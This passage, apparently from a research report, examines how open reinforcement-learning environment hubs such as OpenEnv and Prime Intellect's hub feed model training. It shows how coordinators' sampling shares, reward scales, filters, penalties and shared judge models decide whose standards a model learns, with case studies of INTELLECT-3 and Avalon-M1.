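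Private sellers also take part in the open collections. OpenEnv's committee includes Fleet AI, which builds environments, and Mercor, which hires specialists to produce training data. OpenEnv also lists the data companies Scale AI, Surge AI and Turing as supporters. A shared format helps these businesses because customers' training software can run their products without special code. Some of them also publish samples. The *Open RL* environment, for example, uses 40 science and mathematics problems from a public Turing dataset, and a judge model scores each answer 0 or 1.

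Prime Intellect justified opening its hub by arguing that this private market would leave open models behind, "entrenching" the big laboratories' lead. The company believes open models could set the state of the art with a strong open supply of environments.

There is reasonable evidence that environments matter this much. Kolavi and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 team attributed most of the model's improvement over Qwen3 in later training to using many more tasks and environments. But Alibaba is a counterexample to part of the argument, because it publishes the weights of many of its models. It trained Qwen3-Coder with 20,000 environments running in parallel. MiniMax, another Chinese developer that publishes model weights, has trained with hundreds of thousands. The closed supply of environments evidently didn't stop these companies, which could afford to operate at that scale, but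 it is a bigger obstacle for a university group or a small start-up.

The open collections give such groups thousands of free environments, though it is unclear how many are good enough for a serious training run. In the OpenEnv proposal *RFC008 Environment auto validation*, zkwentz, jspisak and Darktex write that the hub's growth has made it increasingly hard to tell which environments are worth adding to a training collection. Reasoning Gym has stronger evidence behind it. Stojanovski and colleagues found that training a model on its algorithmic puzzles also improved the model's algebra and geometry, and that training on the library raised scores on outside benchmarks.

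Large laboratories with closed models can also train on permissively licensed environments from the open collections, alongside others they have bought or built. Open collections can keep smaller developers from being shut out, but they do not take away the large laboratories' extra environments.

According to Hugging Face, the largest laboratories also have an advantage because they train each model to work in their own harness, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, while users of open models combine whatever harness and model they like. More environments alone would not close that gap. OpenEnv is meant to help by connecting any harness to any training software.

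Prime Intellect's argument is right about access but too optimistic about catching up. Prime Intellect also focuses on who can build a capable model and says little about who decides how that model should behave. A small developer that trains on open environments still chooses the mix of environments on its contributors' behalf, just as a large laboratory does.

### How a technical standard can limit content

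An environment on an acceptable subject can still fit poorly into a collection, because training software usually expects one number for each attempt. An author with several criteria has to merge them. SETA, a set of 1,376 terminal tasks on OpenReward, includes a separate file for each task that converts that task's test results into one number.

This is harmless when all the criteria serve an agreed goal, but more awkward when the author wants to represent a disagreement. Suppose the question in an environment is whether a school should ban phones, and a panel of parents and a panel of teachers each rate every reply from 0 to 1.

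| Reply | Parents' rating | Teachers' rating | Average | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a ban | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Opposes a ban | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sets out both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the author submits the average rating, all three replies score 0.5. The group-relative method then gives every reply an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing, even though the panels disagreed sharply about two of the replies. If the author submits the lower rating instead, the group's average is about 0.17. The balanced reply then has an advantage of about 0.33 and the other two have about −0.17, so training favours balance. The author has to choose how to combine the panels' opinions because the standard has no way to represent an unresolved disagreement.

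Some formats let an author attach extra information. OpenReward's response format, for instance, has an optional field for it next to the reward. Training software that reads only the reward would ignore separate ratings stored there unless the coordinator wrote code to use them. The author could also publish two environments, one for parents and one for teachers. The coordinator would then settle the disagreement by deciding how much to train on each.

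Atropos is more flexible in that its environments can define an advantage for each token, according to Nous Research's *Atropos Integration $2500 Bounty*. An author could use this to encourage the accurate part of a reply while discouraging a condescending sentence in it. OpenReward can also give feedback on parts of an attempt by returning a reward after each tool call. But each token or step still gets one number, so neither format preserves disagreement about it.

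*Reasoning Gym*, from open-thought, has a tighter restriction, requiring answers that an algorithm can verify. A puzzle can have many correct solutions, as a Rubik's Cube does, but a program must be able to recognise them all. An environment that rewarded tactful advice to a grieving person would not qualify, however well designed, and a maintainer could reject it without having any view about tact.

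OpenEnv has tried to avoid this sort of influence. In June 2026, Hugging Face called it "a protocol layer, not a reward framework", and said it would not dictate how authors define rewards. The project offers tools for building rubrics, but it plans to let authors keep their scoring in other libraries. This leaves authors free to reward almost anything they can express as a number, and also makes it easier to separate their tasks from their judgement. For example, a coordinator could take the phone-ban questions, discard both panels and score the replies with its own judge model.

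OpenEnv could also become more selective. The proposal by zkwentz and colleagues would test whether a training run of about 500 steps produces a learning signal on a known model. An environment that rewards a behaviour the model almost never shows might fail this test, even if the behaviour were desirable. None of the proposed tests checks what the environment rewards or whose values it reflects.

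### What contributors can withhold

These collections give contributors little control once their work is public. OpenEnv requires contributions to its repository to use the project's licence, so a contributor can't reserve the right to approve each training run. In any of the public repositories, a coordinator can copy an environment and run it privately, and the author may never find out.

Coordinators often have a practical reason to make a copy. Kolavi and colleagues describe an example training step with 64 tasks and eight attempts at each, which needs 512 environments running at once. In the tests they cite, Hugging Face's free hosting could handle only about 128. A coordinator running this example would need more powerful machines, which the contributor would not control.

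A contributor who hosts their own environment has slightly more power. The Open Reward Standard is a public protocol, and Hugging Face's *OpenReward Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains that the same environment can run on the platform, on someone's own servers or on a laptop. If the contributor kept the code private and offered access only through their own server, they could switch the server off when they disagreed with how someone was using the environment. This is the closest thing to a veto in any of the collections, but it applies only to the contributor's own environment, which the coordinator could replace and continue training.

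The arrangement is similar for companies that sell environments. A seller could in principle negotiate conditions on how a lab uses its environments, but Epoch AI found that sellers don't always know what happens to the environments after the sale.

A seat on OpenEnv's committee does not give Prime Intellect or Microsoft a say in another member's training mix. Nous Research and NVIDIA train their own models and choose the environments for those runs. Outsiders can propose an environment to them but have no formal way to make them use it.

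## How does a trainer turn many environments into one objective?

An environment's author decides how to score an attempt, but a training run adjusts only one model, so the training software has to combine the scores from every environment in the mix. The coordinator controls how it does this, partly through numbers in a settings file and partly through the side effects of rules meant to make training faster.

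### The combined objective

Suppose the mix contains *N* environments. Each has a sampling share *p*, the fraction of training tasks that come from it, and an average reward *R*, which the model currently earns on those tasks. The shares add up to 1. In the simplest case, training tries to increase the total

*J* = *p*₁*R*₁ + *p*₂*R*₂ + … + *p*_N*R*_N

In a mix of 50% mathematics, 30% programming and 20% personal advice, a model that earns average rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 has a weighted total of 0.52. An adjustment that raises the mathematics reward by 0.04 and lowers the advice reward by 0.05 brings the total to 0.53. Because the total rises and the formula sets no minimum for any single environment, training favours the adjustment even though the advice gets worse by the standard its environment's author set.

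If the coordinator also penalises drift from the starting model, the total becomes *J* − *b* × *D*, the usual form in RLHF Book's *Lecture 3*. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its replies have shifted, and *b* sets the strength of the penalty. Clay and colleagues write an equivalent formula that divides the reward by a constant instead of multiplying the penalty by a constant.

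### Shares, scales and lengths

Most environments on a large hub will be left out of any particular run, so their share of its training batches is zero. Prime Intellect's *Configuration* shows how a coordinator sets the shares for the rest. In its example, a set of school mathematics problems has a ratio of 3 and a text-reversal exercise has a ratio of 1, so they supply 75% and 25% of the batches. If the coordinator doesn't set any ratios, the included environments get equal shares.

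Giving each environment an equal share of the mix favors authors who split their work into more environments. In a mix of ten environments, each gets 10%. If one author splits their environment in two without changing the tasks, those tasks get two shares out of 11, or about 18%.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how General Reasoning, the company behind OpenReward, trained a model on 147 environments. Science and education account for 15% of those environments but about 85% of the tasks. The team chose an environment first and then a task within it, so that subjects with many tasks would not dominate. Drawing tasks at random from one long list would also have been defensible, but it would have raised the share of science and education from about 15% to about 85%.

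An environment's effect also depends on the scale of its rewards. By default, Prime Intellect's software doesn't correct for scale when it calculates advantages. If one author scores replies from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, the second environment's advantages can be ten times as large, and so can its effect on the model. A coordinator can remove this difference by dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Prime Intellect's *bring your own algorithms* gives code for this. But the division also magnifies trivial differences. A group in which half the replies score 0.50 and half score 0.51 then affects the model as much as a group split evenly between 0 and 1.

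The length of attempts has a similar effect. Prime Intellect says its software gives every token in a batch the same weight by default, so tasks with long attempts dominate the adjustment. Suppose a coordinator samples two environments equally, and attempts average 10,000 tokens in a programming environment and 500 in an advice environment. Programming then supplies about 95% of the tokens used in training. An alternative setting, meant to stop replies from growing too quickly, gives each group of attempts equal weight regardless of length. It would also greatly increase the advice environment's influence.

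### What a difficulty filter does to the shares

A difficulty filter drops groups in which every attempt has the same score. For a task scored pass or fail, let *s* be the solve rate, the chance that any one attempt passes. Both Senghaas and colleagues and Zarov and colleagues used groups of 16. All 16 attempts pass with probability *s*¹⁶ and all fail with probability (1 − *s*)¹⁶, so the chance of a mixed, usable group is

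1 − *s*¹⁶ − (1 − *s*)¹⁶

| Solve rate | Chance that a group has mixed scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 81% |
| 1% or 99% | 15% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 1.6% |

Suppose a coordinator samples two environments equally, and the model's solve rate is 50% on every task in one and 1% on every task in the other. If 128 groups are drawn from each, all 128 from the first environment are usable, but only about 19 from the second are. The first environment then makes up 87% of the usable groups and the second 13%, although the settings file lists them at 50% each.

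Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations* describes two points at which the coordinator can apply the filter. By default, the software assembles a batch and then removes the groups with no advantage, so in this example it would train on 147 groups instead of 256. If the coordinator applies the filter earlier, the software keeps sampling until the batch is full, with about 223 groups from the easier environment and 33 from the other. The two environments' shares are the same either way, so most of the additional groups come from the easier one.

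The model would learn nothing from tied groups even if the software kept them, so the filter is not the original cause of the imbalance. Counting usable groups also understates the difference, because most usable groups from the harder environment contain a single success, and the advantages in such a group are small in total. The easier environment supplies about 96% of the summed sizes of all the advantages.

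These figures assume that every task in an environment is equally difficult. An environment where the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half also has an average solve rate of 50%, but supplies no usable groups. Partial credit makes ties less common, so a filter usually removes fewer groups from an environment with graded scores than from an equally hard one scored pass or fail. An author who awards partial credit may therefore gain influence over the model without asking for it.

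Coordinators can also filter tasks before training starts. For INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues had small Qwen3 models attempt each mathematics, programming, science and logic task eight or 16 times, and used the results to remove tasks that were too easy. The abilities of other models therefore helped determine what INTELLECT-3 was trained on. During reinforcement learning, the team also stopped sampling any task that INTELLECT-3 had solved on every attempt.

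Removing tasks permanently makes sense for arithmetic, but it could cause problems in an environment that rewards a disposition. If the model already gives tactful replies on every attempt, the filter would remove the tasks that reward tact. If training in other environments later made the model blunter, those tasks would no longer be there to correct it.

### Penalties and replaced rewards

The coordinator can add rewards and penalties that no environment's author asked for. Avalon-M1 works as a small organisation, in which one copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others. Zarov and colleagues penalised attempts that hired fewer copies than the budget allowed, to teach the model to work in a group. They also penalised tool calls that were badly formed or caused errors. Environment authors are unlikely to object to the tool-call penalties, but the hiring penalty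 teaches the model to delegate on tasks whose authors may not have cared whether it did.

To discourage inaction in several environments with negative rewards, Zarov and colleagues left attempts that earned exactly zero out of training. If the other attempts in a group have lost money, for instance, an attempt that did nothing is above average, and training would encourage it. But staying out of a bad market can be good judgement, so an environment's author and a coordinator might disagree about whether inaction deserves credit.

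Zarov and colleagues also chose how the model should treat risk. Suppose one trading strategy always increases its money by 10%, while another triples it half the time and loses everything the other half. The risky strategy has the higher average, at 1.5 times the original amount against 1.1, so training on average wealth would favour it. For long-term objectives such as maximising wealth, they used their own method, which gives much more weight to large losses and, under their settings, favours the safe strategy. The environment can report the same profits and losses with either training method.

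Prime Intellect's software offers an optional length penalty that lowers the scores of attempts that use more tokens and turns. The penalty applies fully on tasks the model always solves and weakens as the solve rate falls. A coordinator might add it to save computing time, but it would then train the model towards shorter explanations even if an environment's author wanted patient, thorough ones.

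The coordinator can even train on an environment without using its author's reward. In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *prime-rl gets an Algorithms layer* announced that coordinators could choose a different training method for each environment. One of these methods is on-policy distillation. The model attempts the tasks itself, but it learns by matching the probabilities that a fixed teacher model gives to each token. The environment's author still supplies the tasks and the harness, but the teacher determines which replies the model is trained towards.

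### Environments that reward opposite behaviour

Adding the rewards together causes little trouble when every environment rewards correct answers, because a model can usually get better at mathematics and programming at once. It is more of a problem when authors disagree, as in the two earlier environments where adults ask whether to lend a large amount of money to a relative. The first gives 1 for a clear recommendation and 0 for setting out both sides, and the second does the reverse. Their prompts are indistinguishable, so the model can't tell which author's scoring rule applies.

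Let *p* be the first environment's share and *q* the probability that the model makes a recommendation. The average reward is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*

This is a straight line in *q*, so its highest point is at one end. With *p* = 0.6, a model that always recommends earns 0.6 on average, one that recommends 60% of the time earns 0.52, and one that never recommends earns 0.4. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy is to follow the majority environment every time. If a coordinator gave the two authors 60% and 40% of the mix, hoping for a model that sometimes did each, they would be training it towards always recommending.

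A penalty can preserve some of both behaviours. If the starting model recommends with probability *q*₀, the penalised total is highest when

ln[*q* / (1 − *q*)] = ln[*q*₀ / (1 − *q*₀)] + (2*p* − 1) / *b*

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of recommending, or the log-odds. Training raises it by (2*p* − 1)/*b*. With *p* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1, the rise is 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A model that started at even odds would then recommend about 88% of the time. The table shows how the result varies with *b*.

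| Penalty strength *b* | Probability of recommending, with *p* = 0.6 and even starting odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.49 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% |
| No penalty | 100% |

Setting *b* to about 0.49 makes the split in behaviour match the 60:40 split in the mix, but matching a 90:10 split would require about 0.36. Penalties in practice can be far weaker than either. An example recipe for training a reasoning model in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets *b* to 0.001, which in this case would be almost the same as no penalty.

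The result also depends on the starting model, which neither author controls. If the model initially recommended 10% of the time, training on the same 60:40 mix with *b* = 0.1 would raise that to 45%, so the minority author's preferred behaviour would still be slightly more common.

Reward scale can reverse the result. If the second author scores replies from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and the software doesn't correct for scale, the 40% environment contributes 0.8 for setting out both sides while the 60% environment contributes 0.6 for recommending, so training favours setting out both sides. The outcome depends on each environment's share multiplied by its reward scale, and an author can change the scale with one line of code.

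The conclusion that the majority wins outright assumes only two kinds of reply. Suppose a third kind sets out both sides and then makes a tentative recommendation, and each author gives it partial credit of 0.7 despite not fully agreeing with it. It earns 0.7 on average whatever the shares are, more than the 0.6 from always recommending. Training would then favour the compromise unless one environment's share rose above 70%.

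These results also describe where training is heading, which a short run may never reach. With a 60:40 mix, the two environments' pushes mostly cancel, leaving a net push a fifth as strong as either would have alone, so the model could stay in the middle for a long time. A filter that drops all tied groups treats both environments alike, because a group in which every reply makes a recommendation is tied in either of them. But the rule for INTELLECT-3 permanently removed only the tasks that the model always passed. In this example, it would mainly remove tasks from the majority environment as the model learned to recommend, which could eventually leave the other environment with more tasks.

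### Cues and voting rules

The conflict largely disappears if the prompts differ. If the first author's prompts describe the model as a financial adviser and the second author's describe it as a counsellor, the model can learn to make a recommendation in the first setting and set out both sides in the second, earning the full reward of 1 in each. With the same penalty strength of 0.1 and even starting odds, it would follow the relevant author more than 99.9% of the time. The shares would no longer determine which behaviour it learned in each setting, though they would still affect how quickly it learned them.

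With this solution, the model has no cue when somebody asks about a loan without mentioning an adviser or a counsellor, and neither environment determines what it should do then. The model could also learn an accidental cue. Environments often have their own instructions, tools and answer formats, so a model might learn to recommend only when a prompt looks like the first author's. Both authors could then see high scores in training while neither had much effect on ordinary conversations.

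Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, addresses similar conflicts. The combined objective works like a weighted utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's weighted satisfaction and picks the option with the highest total. This rule requires a common scale for satisfaction, and it can leave a minority with nothing. Both problems appear in the loan example.

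Other rules would produce different models. A rule that scores each reply by its lowest rating, as in the phone-ban example, would favour the compromise reply about the loan. Proportional representation gives each group a share of the seats instead of choosing a single winner, but it is harder to apply to a model's replies. A model that made recommendations to a random 60% of users would represent the authors accurately, but users would have no reason to want chance to decide how they were advised. A cue that the user controls seems better because it lets the person affected choose between the authors' standards, but this is only possible if the coordinator keeps the standards separate instead of averaging them.

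### Avalon-M1's automatic sampler

A coordinator doesn't have to set each environment's share by hand. Senghaas and colleagues tuned INTELLECT-3's mix during training to balance the model's performance across subjects. Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1 with an automatic sampler that favours environments whose rewards are changing.

At each training step, the sampler compares an environment's average reward with its average at the previous step, and divides the change by the amount that the reward usually varies. It then smooths these changes over roughly 140 steps to get a trend, *g*. The probability of choosing an environment is proportional to

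exp(|*g*| / *τ*)

where the vertical bars mean that the sampler ignores whether the trend is up or down. The temperature *τ* controls how strongly the sampler reacts, and the team set it at 0.1. Suppose one of the 147 environments has a trend of 0.2 and all the others are flat. Its weight is e², or about 7.4 times that of any other environment, so its share rises from about 0.7% to 4.8%. If the temperature were 1, its share would be only about 0.8%.

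Within each environment, a second sampler chooses the tasks. It first goes through untried tasks in random order, then favours tasks on which the model's scores varied widely across attempts. The run used only 30,509 of more than 2.2 million available tasks, so the model probably never ran out of new ones in the largest environments, and the preference for varied scores would have mattered mainly in small environments.

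These rules are meant to make training efficient. A model has little left to learn from an environment it has mastered, so it makes sense to spend less time on it. But a reward can be flat either because the model has mastered the environment or because it has made no progress. The environment sampler gives both cases the same low weight, although an author whose standard is hard to learn might think it needs more training.

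The sampler would also weight two opposed environments in a way that nobody had explicitly chosen. As the model became more likely to recommend, the first environment's average reward would rise and the second's would fall by the same amount. The sampler ignores whether a reward is rising or falling, so it would give both environments the same weight, apart from random variation. A coordinator who thought that the first author's view deserved 60% of the mix would get close to 50% instead. If the rule had counted only rising rewards, it would have favoured whichever environment the model was already moving towards.

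Under automation, the coordinator therefore still makes a choice, but does so by setting the rule. Zarov and colleagues no longer had to decide how much each environment should count on a given day, but they did decide that change should earn an environment more training. They also picked the 147 environments, set the temperature and added some environments partway through the run. They chose the smoothing settings that best predicted the next reward in trial runs. That is a sensible technical test, but it doesn't take into account what any environment rewards.

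One advantage of a published rule over hand tuning is that anyone who knows the formula and the reward curves can calculate roughly what share each environment received and argue about whether the rule was fair. This is much harder when a team says only that it carefully tuned the mix.

Prime Intellect planned in July 2026 to give its software a component that decides which tasks the model attempts. It would handle difficulty filters, schedules that change the task mix over time, and the reuse of old attempts. Having these decisions in one place would make them easier for a coordinator to inspect.

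### One judge model for many rubrics

A mix of environments can contain rubrics by many authors and still apply one standard if the same judge model does all the scoring. How much this matters depends on what the judge has to decide.

Senghaas and colleagues drew the 21,200 problems in INTELLECT-3's mathematics environment from four existing collections. When the rule-based checker rejected an answer, a judge model rechecked it. The judge was CompassVerifier-7B, a small model made for checking answers. Because it rechecked only rejected answers, it gave all four collections a common standard for when two mathematical expressions are the same, slightly more lenient than the rule-based checker alone. Most of the collections' creators would presumably have agreed with its decisions, since a correct answer in an unusual format is still correct. The science environment also used a judge model,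 which the team didn't name.

Avalon-M1 gave its judge more discretion. Zarov and colleagues used GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, to grade all tasks with rubrics. A rubric's criteria might include whether a report is clear, or whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. The rubric's author chooses those criteria, but GLM-5.2 judges whether a report is clear enough to meet them. The team had also used GLM-5.2 to generate the 38,374 examples that Avalon-M1 imitated before reinforcement learning. If GLM-5.2 tends towards a particular style of report, Avalon-M1 could have learned that style from the examples and then received higher scores for keeping it.

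A shared judge's bias can outweigh an author's deliberate choice, because averaging the environments shrinks a preference that appears in only one of them but not a preference that appears in all of them. Suppose ten authors each have 10% of a mix, and one of them gives a bonus of 0.3 for replies that admit uncertainty. The other nine rubrics don't mention it, so the bonus averages 0.03 across the mix. Now suppose the judge adds 0.1 to the score of any reply that sounds confident, whichever rubric it is applying. That addition remains 0.1 when averaged, more than three times the author's bonus.

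Authors can limit the judge's influence by writing more precise rubrics. "The reply names at least two risks of lending the money" leaves less to the judge than "the reply is balanced". But a more precise rubric can also be easier to satisfy mechanically, since a model can name two risks without discussing either sensibly.

The coordinator could also use different judges for different environments. Their biases would partly average out, like the authors' preferences, although judges trained on similar text may well share biases. Several judges would also cost more and make scores harder to compare between environments. Prime Intellect plans to let judge models use tools and take several steps before scoring, so that they can check a reply's claims. That should make them better at catching factual errors, but even after checking every fact about the loan, a judge still has to decide whether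 a recommendation served the user better.

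## Which contributed environments have reached released models?

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on seven environments, all under the company's own name, when its hub listed more than 500. A year later, General Reasoning trained Avalon-M1 on 147 environments, most of which it had built itself. Neither company names a training environment that a volunteer uploaded to a hub. Outsiders influenced both models mainly through collections of tasks that research groups had published and the companies could adapt.

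### INTELLECT-3's seven environments

Senghaas and colleagues give a hub address for each training environment, and all seven begin with `primeintellect`. The table shows how many reinforcement-learning problems each environment had and where its tasks came from.

| Environment | Subject | Problems | Origin of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i3-math` | Mathematics | 21,200 | Skywork-OR1, AceReason-Math, DAPO and ORZ-Hard, all public collections |
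| `i3-code` | Programming | 8,600 | Largely SYNTHETIC-2, an earlier Prime Intellect dataset |
| `i3-science` | Science | 29,300 | MegaScience, a public collection |
| `i3-logic` | Logic | 11,600 | SynLogic, a public collection |
| `deepdive` | Web research | 2,200 | DeepDive, from Z.ai and Tsinghua University |
| `deepswe` and `mini-swe-agent-plus` | Software engineering | No figure | Formats include R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and Multi-SWE-bench |

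The five known counts add up to about 72,900 problems, 40% of them in science and 3% in web research. The model may have trained on these categories in quite different proportions, since the team tuned the mix during the run and did not publish the shares.

The largest gap in the record is in software engineering. Prime Intellect had stored more than 20,000 images (ready-made computer setups) containing code repositories, but Senghaas and colleagues do not say how many training tasks they drew from them. They list the dataset formats their two environments can read, which is weaker evidence than a list of the datasets they used.

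Seven environments out of 500 would be 1.4% of the hub. Senghaas and colleagues wrote that INTELLECT-3 had used "only a small slice" of what was available, and called training on many more community environments a major next step.

This was a modest result, given that Prime Intellect had opened the hub with INTELLECT-3 in mind. None of the seven addresses contains the name of Arcee AI, Groq, Hud.so or WhyPhy Labs, which the company had thanked at the launch for early contributions.

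### Who wrote the tasks and the code

Different groups may write an environment's questions, its scoring code and the package that connects both to the training software. Prime Intellect assembled the packages for INTELLECT-3, but outsiders wrote many of the tasks.

The logic environment gave outsiders the most control over scoring. Prime Intellect adapted both the problems and the programs that check the answers from SynLogic, so SynLogic's creators largely decided what counted as a solution. In mathematics and science, Prime Intellect took the questions and reference answers from existing collections but chose how to compare the model's replies with those answers.

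The programming environment took design inspiration from DeepCoder, an outside project, but relied heavily on SYNTHETIC-2. All seven people credited with the release of SYNTHETIC-2 also worked on INTELLECT-3.

INTELLECT-3's web-research training used difficult questions that researchers at Z.ai and Tsinghua had created from public databases of linked facts, with help from language models. Prime Intellect's team built its own version of the environment around these questions, with tools for searching, opening pages and submitting an answer. To test it, they trained a small Qwen3 model on 884 example attempts and then ran 122 steps of reinforcement learning, during which the model learned to do the task. Z.ai had also made INTELLECT-3's base model, so one outside company influenced both the model's starting point and its web-research training without having to upload an environment to the hub.

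The software-engineering environments also started from other people's work. One uses a modified version of the R2E-Gym agent program, in which Senghaas and colleagues replaced the tool that ends an attempt because the model was filling in a field that did nothing. The other uses a modified version of mini-swe-agent-plus, in which they changed the prompt and had the model issue commands through tool calls instead of code blocks. These changes affect how a model works on a bug, but the repository's tests still determine whether the bug is fixed.

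The address `primeintellect` identifies an environment's owner, who may not have written all the code. Contributors who earn bounties submit their work to a repository that the company controls, so an outsider's code could appear under the company's name. Senghaas and colleagues do not credit individual programmers for each environment, so their report does not show whether staff wrote all seven.

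There is better evidence about who prepared the data. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3-RL*, a dataset on Hugging Face, has separate sections for mathematics, code, science and logic. Two contributors made all 34 changes recorded in its history, and the latest came from Mika Senghaas, the first author of the INTELLECT-3 report.

Their edits affected what the model could learn. One removed science examples with long answers and zero reward, which shifted the science set towards questions with short answers and away from those that call for an explanation. The change may still have been sensible, since long answers are harder to check and a model learns little from tasks that never earn a reward.

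There is some evidence that people moved from outside organisations to Prime Intellect, though none of it concerns a volunteer on the hub. Daniel Auras, one of INTELLECT-3's 22 authors, did part of his work on the model while at another company, ellamind. Senghaas and colleagues do not specify which part. In July 2026, Prime Intellect credited him alongside its team for the release of 23 tasksets, which suggests that he had joined the company.

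A second possible case involves DeepSWE, a programming model with the same name as one of the seven environments. According to Together AI, the model's developers trained it on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks using only reinforcement learning. DeepSWE and INTELLECT-3 both list an Ameen Patel as an author. If this is the same person, someone who helped develop an outside model later worked on Prime Intellect's, but a shared name isn't proof.

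### What the October statement could mean

On 27 October 2025, Prime Intellect wrote that it had "already been training and evaluating INTELLECT-3" on environments and evaluations from the community. A month later, it listed only its own training environments, though this doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier statement.

The October statement covers evaluation as well as training, so the company may have used community packages mainly to test the model. But the six benchmark environments that Senghaas and colleagues list for the final evaluation also have `primeintellect` addresses.

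The team may also have used community environments in trial runs. In the release announcement, Senghaas and colleagues write that the two months of work on the computing cluster included several experiments to compare training choices. If the team used an environment only in those experiments, its author would have helped them make decisions, but the released model would not have learned from that environment's rewards.

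Outsiders might also have written some of the code in the seven company environments. In the technical report, Senghaas and colleagues describe all the environments they used as "contributed to our Environments Hub", but the contributors could have been outsiders, staff or both.

The most direct evidence that other environments were used comes from the second round of supervised fine-tuning, which included DeepSeek-R1's examples from the hub. Senghaas and colleagues say only that these came from "other environments", so we can't tell how many of those environments belonged to outsiders.

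These examples made up 0.9% of the supervised data, or 1.9 billion of the roughly 220 billion tokens in the nine listed datasets. NVIDIA's published post-training data supplied about 208 billion tokens, or 95%, though NVIDIA had contributed none of the seven hub environments.

The 0.9% is the environment examples' share of the datasets' total size, but they could have made up a larger share of the training. In the first round, the model went through each example once, at about 33 million tokens per step. The second round lasted 800 steps and covered its data twice. If its steps were the same size, it would have included about 26 billion tokens, or 13 billion seen twice, so the team could have used only part of the large datasets. If the team also included all of the environment examples, they would have made up about 14% of the second round and about 1.6% of the two rounds together.

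Even with this larger share, the environments' contributors would have chosen only the tasks, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the replies that INTELLECT-3 imitated. A contributor's reward function would have influenced what the model imitated if the team had kept only high-scoring replies. Senghaas and colleagues mention standardising the format of tool calls and filtering for English, but not filtering by score. The English filter also reduced variety, since an environment in another language would have contributed few examples or none.

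### Avalon-M1's environments

General Reasoning trained Avalon-M1 on far more environments, 147 in total. Zarov and colleagues report that the company built most of them itself and added many open ones. Its own environments focused mainly on quantitative finance, scientific research and machine learning, where its team had experience. In others, the model had to rebuild popular open-source software in a different programming language, and the rest ranged from simulations to office work.

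Staff expertise therefore helped determine the subjects. Financial services account for 21 environments, while industry and infrastructure account for four. People tend to write tasks about what they know, and the coordinator had hired people who knew finance, so the difference need not reflect a judgement that models should be trained more on finance than on industry and infrastructure.

Zarov and colleagues name ten open sources:

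| Subject | Open environments named |
|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | FineProofs-RL and Nemotron-Math-Proofs-v3 |
| Repairing software | SWE-rebench V2, SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym |
| Terminal use | Endless Terminals, Terminal-Lego, TerminalHorizon and TMax-15K |
| A release that includes coding tasks | MiMo-V2.6, from Xiaomi |

This is much stronger evidence than a catalogue count because the model's developers name these sources as part of its training. The list also shows which kinds of outside work they found useful, mostly proofs, software and terminal commands, where people largely agree on what counts as success. Judging by the names, none of the ten is about manners, politics or personal advice.

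If each source counted as one environment, the ten would make up about 7% of the 147. The true share may be higher, because the list gives only examples and the Xiaomi release could contain several environments. Outsiders' share of the tasks could be much larger. Prime Intellect's counts for SWE-rebench V2, R2E-Gym, Terminal-Lego and TMax add up to about 65,000 tasks, while Avalon-M1's whole software category has about 91,500. If General Reasoning put all four sets of tasks in that category and loaded them in full, outsiders wrote most of Avalon-M1's software tasks.

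Contributing a large collection of tasks didn't guarantee that the model would train on many of them, however. Avalon-M1 trained on 30,509 tasks, about 1.4% of those available and an average of 208 per environment, so it could have trained on only a few hundred tasks from a collection of 15,000. Zarov and colleagues also added many of the open environments partway through the run, as their creators released them, and nearly all of them needed repairs.

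R2E-Gym has the clearest record of reuse. Its Berkeley creators published tasks that developers used to train DeepSWE and Avalon-M1, and Prime Intellect adapted R2E-Gym's agent program for INTELLECT-3. The creators did not have to negotiate a place in any training mix, but they also had no control over how much influence each developer gave their work.

Environments could probably influence Avalon-M1 more than they could INTELLECT-3, because Avalon-M1 was trained on much less supervised data. General Reasoning used 600 million tokens of supervised examples and went through them three times, for about 1.8 billion training tokens. INTELLECT-3's supervised datasets were more than 100 times the size of Avalon-M1's. Zarov and colleagues kept their set small to limit the bias it would introduce and to encourage the model to explore during reinforcement learning. Both models still inherited a great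 deal from pretraining, so the amount of supervised text is only a rough guide to how much the environments could change them.

### Measuring the variety of Avalon-M1's tasks

Zarov and colleagues divide their environments into eight sectors:

| Sector | Environments | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 48 | 91,483 |
| Science and education | 22 | 1,864,593 |
| Financial services | 21 | 10,116 |
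| Life sciences and healthcare | 16 | 20,552 |
| Information and media | 15 | 198,425 |
| Recreation and games | 13 | 5,452 |
| Professional services | 8 | 10,619 |
| Industry and infrastructure | 4 | 199 |

Eight sectors sounds broad, but a mix with 140 environments in one sector and one in each of the others would also have eight. Ecologists deal with a similar problem when a forest has many species but most of the trees belong to one. They calculate an effective number, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity. The same calculation works for sectors. If *p*₁ to *p*₈ are the shares of environments in the eight sectors, then

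effective number = exp[−(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *p*₈ ln *p*₈)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If all the sectors were the same size, the result would be 8. If one sector had all the environments, it would be 1. Software's share is 48/147, or 0.327, and its term *p* ln *p* is about −0.365. The eight terms add up to −1.873, and exp(1.873) is about 6.5. By this measure, Avalon-M1's environments were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly over six and a half sectors.

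Another common formula gives more weight to the largest sectors. It takes the reciprocal of the chance that two environments picked at random, with replacement, come from the same sector. That chance is about 18%, which gives an effective number of 5.5 sectors.

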